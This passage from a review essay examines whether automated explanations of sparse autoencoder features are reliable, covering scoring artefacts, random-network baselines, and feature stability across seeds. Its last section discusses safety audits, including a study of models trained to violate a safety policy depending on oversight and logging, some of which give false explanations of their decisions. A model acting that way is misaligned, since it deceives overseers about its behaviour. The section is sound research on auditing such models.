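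Removing the clues also changed the gap between the two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries by 0.004. But Llama's results put the smaller dictionary slightly ahead with either set of marks, so the test never reproduced the published gap.

Chen tested whether the centre-token clue changes how features rank, using Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Chen used Jev to score simulations for 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on web passages cut at random positions, which lack the clue. The two rankings had the correlation of 0.73 reported earlier, which by Chen's preregistered rule did not show that the clue reorders features. But when Chen planted an artificial clue in half of the features, the same test did not detect harm in any of 200 attempts. The planted clue raised scores without changing the order much, so it remains unknown whether the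 test would catch a real reordering.

Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the web passages. The web passages were longer and did not have the strongest activation at the centre, and either difference could explain the gap. When Chen varied length and position separately, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, while centring the strongest activation lowered it by 0.006.

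The web passages also gave the best evidence that a scorer can use an explanation. Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when each feature received another feature's explanation. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Always predicting the centre token scored 0.003.

Even a clean simulation score mixes two abilities, which are telling strong passages from weak ones and finding the right tokens within a passage. Chen separates them by splitting the correlation into two terms:

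$$r=r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{u\hat u}+r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-u)(1-\hat u)} .$$

Here $u$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat u$ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between the true and predicted passage averages is $r_{\text{between}}$, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average from its token values. Of Jev's 0.331, 0.285 came from the second term. Someone who predicted each passage's true average for every token in it would score $\sqrt u$. For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, that score would average 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160.

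### Reporting a score beside an explanation-free rule

Chen proposes that researchers report every score next to the best explanation-free rule on the same items. The score would count as evidence about an explanation $e$ only if

$$\mathrm{score}(f;e)>S_{\mathcal G}\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{score}(f;\tilde e)\le S_{\mathcal G},$$

where $f$ is the scorer, $\tilde e$ is an explanation taken from another feature, and $S_{\mathcal G}$ is the best score from a list $\mathcal G$ of explanation-free rules. On the web passages, the best rule that always predicts the same position scored 0.015. Jev passes against that list, because 0.331 is above 0.015 and 0.013 is below it. The stored GPT-2 fuzzing runs fail, because 0.838 is below 0.969.

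A failure mainly shows that the items are poor. Llama's fuzzing score fails this standard even though Llama was not counting marks, so the failure does not show that the explanations were bad. A pass depends on which rules the analyst lists, and the list can't include a clue that nobody has thought of. Swapping explanations avoids this problem and takes little work, so it seems the more useful half of the proposal. It is still an easy test to pass. "The sea and the coast" is too broad an explanation for feature 4,127, but it would do far better than one about French verbs.

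Chen also recommends cutting passages at random positions, choosing marks the same way for both kinds of item, and reporting the within-passage part of simulation scores.

The study has several limits. The fuzzing results depend on Chen's reconstruction of the marks. The same code reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right. Only one dictionary had enough stored runs for a large test, and the Gemma runs cover just 12 features. Jev's maker has not disclosed its training data, and Chen did not test any current closed language model on simulation.

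### Features of random networks

Even if a scorer uses the explanation properly, a high score may be weak evidence of what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this with networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the network's input. In another they used the model as it was before training.

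Researchers trained SAEs on both trained and random networks and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of the features and scored them by fuzzing. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh random numbers in place of every embedding, so the same word was represented by different numbers each time it appeared. Scores were much lower, so the pipeline does not give high scores to everything.

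The random networks' features were often active on a single word or part of a word. In a network before any training, one feature responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". In a network with random weights, a feature responded to "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described this feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although a one-word explanation would have been better.

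Such features can exist without training because a network starts from the same embedding every time a token appears. Suppose the activations at one layer are $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ contains a few active ingredients and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}.$$

Only the ingredients' directions have changed, so an SAE may still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found that passing word vectors through a small random network made them easier to write as sums of a few ingredients. Random networks may therefore add such structure as well as preserve it. The experiments did not show which effect matters more.

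Training did make a difference that the average scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $v$. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits. One whose activation is split equally among "tide", "ebb", "flood" and "surf" has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, while in random networks it tended to stay low. The largest trained model also had features with both high entropy and high scores. In its random versions, features spread over more tokens tended to score worse.

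The scores were also poor at identifying weak SAEs. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with far fewer features reconstructed the activations much worse, yet their explanations scored about the same. Scores did fall sharply in later layers for SAEs trained on only a million tokens. Heap and colleagues used one family of models and one explainer, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

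### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction each active feature adds to the reconstruction. They built one baseline with fixed random decoder directions, another with a fixed random encoder and trainable thresholds, and a third, "soft-frozen" baseline whose decoder directions can move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

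The next table gives results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction is the share of variance in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing is how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output without changing others.

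| SAE | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To test interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini explain 200 features from each SAE, then use each explanation to classify 50 activating and 50 random passages. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, and the soft-frozen version averaged 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). They conclude that current measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, but they are criticizing the measures, not SAEs in general.

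The headline comparison somewhat favors the baselines because it uses the best one for each measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, but neither matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

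The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests, because its encoder trains freely. An explanation describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. Random activation patterns are therefore usually harder to describe than learned ones, and the detection-style score reflects that difference.

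Even the decoder can learn a good deal. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction almost certainly cannot match a given feature exactly. But it could reach a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with a feature at right angles to its starting point, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

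A separate experiment with artificial data gives stronger evidence that an SAE can score well while finding the wrong features, because the researchers had created the 3,200 true features themselves. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real text.

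### What a high score for a random network means

One commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepted Heap and colleagues' results but attributed them partly to the explanation pipeline. The commenter was also not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model.

This seems largely right. A feature that responds to "papers" is easy to describe whether or not the network has been trained, so a correct description should score high, but that score isn't evidence of something the network learned. The "Stark" example suggests that the pipeline has a separate problem, because an explainer can misdescribe even a very simple feature.

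A feature's origin in the data also does not mean that a trained model ignores it. Training a model to predict text rewards it for tracking patterns in text, so the model may well use many of the patterns that an SAE finds. To find out whether it uses a particular feature, researchers would have to intervene on that feature.

Random baselines can still make a multiverse more informative. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their random baselines alongside any new SAE, using several seeds, and reporting the gap separately for each measure. An analyst comparing dictionaries A and B could add a dictionary trained on a random network and score it under every specification. Suppose A averages 0.90 on detection, B 0.85 and the random network's dictionary 0.87, and the order is the same under every specification. A's lead over B is stable, but A scores only 0.03 above the random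 network's dictionary, compared with 0.40 above guessing.

Average scores could still hide a real advantage for the trained network, since single-word features are easy to explain in any network. A harder test would compare only features that are active on many different tokens. Among these, Heap and colleagues found well-explained features in the trained network that its random versions lacked.

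## Which kinds of conclusion hold up

Researchers use automated explanations to support conclusions ranging from comparisons of averages over hundreds of features to statements about what one feature means. A conclusion is more reliable when it rests on a difference larger than the analyst's choices could produce, and more reliable still when some of the evidence comes from outside the automated pipeline.

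### SAE features are easier to explain than neurons

This comparison has the widest margins. Paulo and colleagues used the same pipeline to score both kinds of unit. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so they counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 or 256 strongest at a given token. The table gives median scores.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
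| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 strongest neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 256 strongest neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 strongest neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The gap in scores between an SAE and the neurons of the same model ranges from 0.11 to 0.30. When Paulo and colleagues varied the text, examples, prompt, explainer and scorer for SAE features, no single change moved a median fuzzing or detection score by more than 0.06. A choice would have to affect neurons and features very differently to reverse the result.

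Anthropic reached the same conclusion with a different model and score in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024). It used Claude 3 Opus to explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet and to predict their activations on new text. The features were significantly easier to explain on average. Researchers also read through 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

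The result is less clear for images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used Gemma 4 12B to explain units of the vision model DINO on bird photographs. SAE features had higher automated interpretability scores than the model's raw activations, but the raw activations scored higher on a separate measure of whether each unit responds to one thing. The automated score was undefined for many raw units in the earlier layers, so its averages exclude those units.

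The number of explanations per unit is the choice most likely to overturn the result for language models, because neurons often have several meanings. Kopf and colleagues' method, which produces five explanations per unit, did much better on GPT-2 XL neurons than on SAE features, but the features came from other models, so it is unclear whether the method or the model made the difference. The missing test would produce several explanations for each neuron and SAE feature from the same layer and score them all the same way.

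Even if features do better on that test, neurons may still be useful, because a neuron that is hard to describe alone can still be a good building block for a circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons are a practical unit for tracing circuits and that recent circuit research has neglected them as a baseline.

### One SAE architecture is more interpretable than another

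The differences between kinds of SAE are much smaller. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 SAEs, covering seven architectures, on eight measures. One measure is a version of detection, with GPT-4o-mini as explainer and scorer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of score has often failed to distinguish between architectures, and cite an Anthropic comparison in which most newer designs scored about the same, though all of them beat the standard ReLU SAE.

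The test makes differences hard to see. It scores each feature by plain accuracy on 14 passages, ten random and four that activate the feature. A scorer that rejected every passage would get 10/14, or 0.71, only 0.29 below a perfect score. The averages are still precise because the test covers 1,000 features per SAE. If scores within an SAE had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average would be about 0.005. A small gap could therefore be statistically significant and still come from something other than the architecture.

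Sparsity and dictionary size are two likely causes of score differences between sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with fewer active features per token are often easier to interpret, and that larger dictionaries generally get higher automated scores. An analyst who compares one design at 50 active features per token with another at 200 may be measuring the effect of sparsity rather than design. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several sparsity levels between 20 and 200 active features per token.

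SAEBench found clearer differences on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of the eight, not including automated interpretability. Two of those five, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, later failed Chanin's checks. On a third, which tests how well single features identify known concepts, scores fell within a narrow range. The remaining two are editing single facts and avoiding absorption. Absorption happens when a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has taken over, as when a feature for words starting with S is inactive on a few of them. The claim that Matryoshka SAEs show less absorption in Gemma 2 2B is well supported, but it is much narrower than the claim that they are more interpretable.

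*CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark, ranked the designs differently. It tested 36 SAEs of six designs on Gemma 2 2B and rated top-k and p-anneal the most interpretable. In SAEBench, p-anneal was among the weakest at reconstructing activations. CE-Bench did not test Matryoshka SAEs, so the two benchmarks do not directly contradict each other about which design is best.

An analyst might care about interpretability mainly as a guide to which SAE will be best for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE the SAEBench interpretability score and a steering score, for which a language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Kendall's $\tau$ measures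 how well two rankings agree. If there are no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

$\tau$ was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where $\tau$ was 0.54, and disappeared among those with many active features. When the researchers kept only features that strongly changed the model's next-word predictions, steering improved a great deal, but $\tau$ dropped to about zero. Noise in either score would lower $\tau$, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. But someone choosing an SAE for steering would still do better to test steering directly.

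Wang and colleagues trained only one SAE per combination. The missing test is a full multiverse analysis of several SAEs of each design, matched for size and sparsity.

### This feature means X

A conclusion about a single feature depends most on the analyst's choices, because errors can't cancel out as they can in an average over many features. Choosing different passages can change the explanation of feature 4,127 from "sea tides" to "things that rise and fall". Even if the explanation is correct, another SAE might not contain that feature.

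Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of them, and two with about 131,000 each for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one were not shared with any of the other eight.

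A good explanation does not guarantee that a feature will reappear in a second SAE. Shared features had higher detection scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature's explanation, about definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91, although the feature's closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of just 0.27.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature of one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a feature with a similar decoder direction. The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none, so the average describes few of them. The higher figure may reflect the smaller dictionaries,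 the different model or the looser definition of a match, which did not compare encoders. Both studies found that the method of pairing features made little difference.

Features that reappear also matter more to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of explanations for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88 per cent accuracy from the explanation alone. An analyst with only one SAE can therefore treat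 an explanation about fragments of words as a sign that the feature may be unstable.

A feature that fails to reappear is not necessarily noise. Suppose one SAE has three features whose directions are at right angles to each other. Another SAE can cover the same three-dimensional space with three different directions. If one of these lies midway between the original three, its cosine similarity with each is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$, below the threshold of 0.7, so it counts as having no match. In the real SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the space they covered together was much the same from one seed to the next.

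A feature can respond to references to tides even if it never reappears when the SAE is retrained. But the claim that the model has a separate unit for tides is much harder to defend if other SAEs divide up the same activations differently. Paulo and Belrose therefore advise treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a list of the features the model really uses.

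Retraining and high detection scores don't show what a feature does to the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often draw causal conclusions from correlations. Explanations of a feature's effects can pass a causal test. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, features of a trained SAE had clearly higher intervention scores than features of a random SAE, and the correct explanations scored higher than explanations taken from other features.

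*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat automatic explanations as hypotheses. Besides testing an explanation on new passages and near misses, an analyst could look for a similar feature in retrained SAEs and explain that one from scratch. Doing this for a large sample of features, while varying the seed and the pipeline together, would show how often a feature that reappears also keeps its explanation, but no study has done so.

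### These features matter for a behaviour

Researchers often select features that are active when a model does something, then read those features' explanations to find out what the model is tracking. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, did this with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B as the models rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They recorded which features were active just before the model gave its rating, and kept those that were active disproportionately often on either the summaries experts had rated highly or the ones they had rated poorly.

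This gave 140 different features for Gemma, of which 113 had explanations on Neuronpedia. One small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had written all of them from the features' strongest examples. Haldar and colleagues sorted the features by explanation:

| Subject of the explanation | Features |
|---|---|
| Numbers or quantities | 36 |
| Code or markup | 21 |
| Greetings | 6 |
| Other topics with no clear link to evaluating text | 50 |
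| No explanation available | 27 |

Only a few of the selected features had explanations obviously related to summary quality, such as "errors and mistakes". An analyst searching Neuronpedia for features about coherence or fluency would have missed nearly all of those selected.

The sorting depends on one explainer and one rule for choosing examples. The strongest examples came from general web text, where a feature might respond to numbers in sums, but in the rating task the model was about to write a number from 1 to 5. A different explainer, given passages from the rating task, might describe the same features quite differently. Haldar and colleagues leave that test to future work.

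But they had another way to check that the features were relevant. For each criterion, they trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the experts' ratings from the selected features, and tested it on 320 summaries used in neither the selection nor the training. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and a negative value is systematic disagreement.

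| Criterion | Gemma's own rating | Probe on Gemma's features | Qwen's own rating | Probe on Qwen's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better than the models' own ratings in seven of eight cases, though the gains for relevance could be due to chance. Part of the advantage comes from learning how the experts use the scale. A probe given only the model's probabilities for the five ratings raised agreement on fluency to 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. The selected features added about another 0.2. A probe that used only surface properties of the summaries, such as length and punctuation, never achieved agreement above 0.14.

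This kind of outside check can support a claim because it doesn't depend on the explanations. The probes use only the features' values, so replacing all 113 explanations would not change any figure in the table. The experts who gave the ratings knew nothing about the SAE, so a bias in the explainer or scorer could not have produced the agreement.

The check supports the claim that the selected features carry information about quality, but it does not show what any of them means or that they are the only features that matter. For coherence, a probe on the active features that Haldar and colleagues had not selected from Gemma reached 0.62, compared with 0.68 for the selected ones. The selection was fairly repeatable. When the researchers selected features separately from two halves of the training data, the overlap for Gemma averaged 86 per cent of the smaller set, about twice what would be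 expected by chance. They did not test other seeds for the SAE. They also did not change the features to see whether the ratings changed, so the models may not use this information when they rate a summary.

Explanations can also point to the right answer. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) reports simulations in which the researchers knew which topics influenced both a supposed cause and its effect. In one setting, the topics were computers and religion. Features that the method selected in at least 40 of 100 simulations had explanations such as mentions of PC motherboard standards and explicit Bible references. Topics are easier to explain than the coherence of a summary, because a topic is visible in the text that activates a feature, while coherence is a property of the whole passage.

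### Safety claims

The most ambitious safety claims need every part of this chain to work. Paulo and Belrose describe researchers' hope that a list of all of a model's features would let them check that the model will never lie. If a developer reported that no feature with an explanation about deception was active during a test, this would be reassuring only if the dictionary contained the relevant features, the explanations identified them, and the features were reliably active whenever the model deceived someone. Retraining shows that one dictionary misses many interpretable features, and the explanations of the rating features show that a search by explanation can easily fail. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

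An auditor would want to know whether the explanations help predict what the model will do. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, given ten facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging was on. The rule used between one and four of these facts. Some models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

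GPT-5.1, acting as the auditor, received ten decisions by a model, usually with the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that this procedure predicted correctly, averaged over three scenarios.

| What the auditor saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
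|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE features with automatic explanations | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

The SAE features and their explanations made no reliable difference, even when the model's own account was missing or false, which is when an auditor would most need them. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affects the decision, helped in all three conditions. The auditor could therefore use internal evidence, so an inability to do so can't explain why the SAE features didn't help.

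The first row matters as much as the third. An auditor with SAE features who predicted 75 per cent of decisions correctly might seem to have learned something from them, but the ten example decisions were enough to do that. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

$$\text{gain in accuracy}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)} .$$

Here $Y$ is the model's decision on a new case $X$, $W$ is the tool's output, $D$ is the set of example decisions and $V$ is the model's own explanation. $I$ is the information the tool provides about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If $I$ is zero, the tool cannot help even a perfect auditor. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

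To find out why the SAE features failed, Zhong and colleagues checked whether each tool scored facts that the rule used higher than facts it ignored. Scores from gradient methods separated the two well, with an AUC above 0.79, while the SAE scores were at chance, about 0.50. One way of calculating the SAE scores added up the activity of features whose explanations mentioned a fact, which can give a high score just because the fact appears in the text, whether or not the model uses it.

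The experiment does not show whether the explanations or the features were at fault. The SAEs came from an existing collection for Gemma 2, and none was trained on a model with a hidden rule. The features may therefore have missed the rule, in which case better explanations would not help. Training probes directly on the feature values, as Haldar and colleagues did, could distinguish between the two. If the probes identified the relevant facts, the problem would lie with the explanations or how the auditor received them. If the probes failed, it would make sense to train an SAE on the altered model before trying another explainer.
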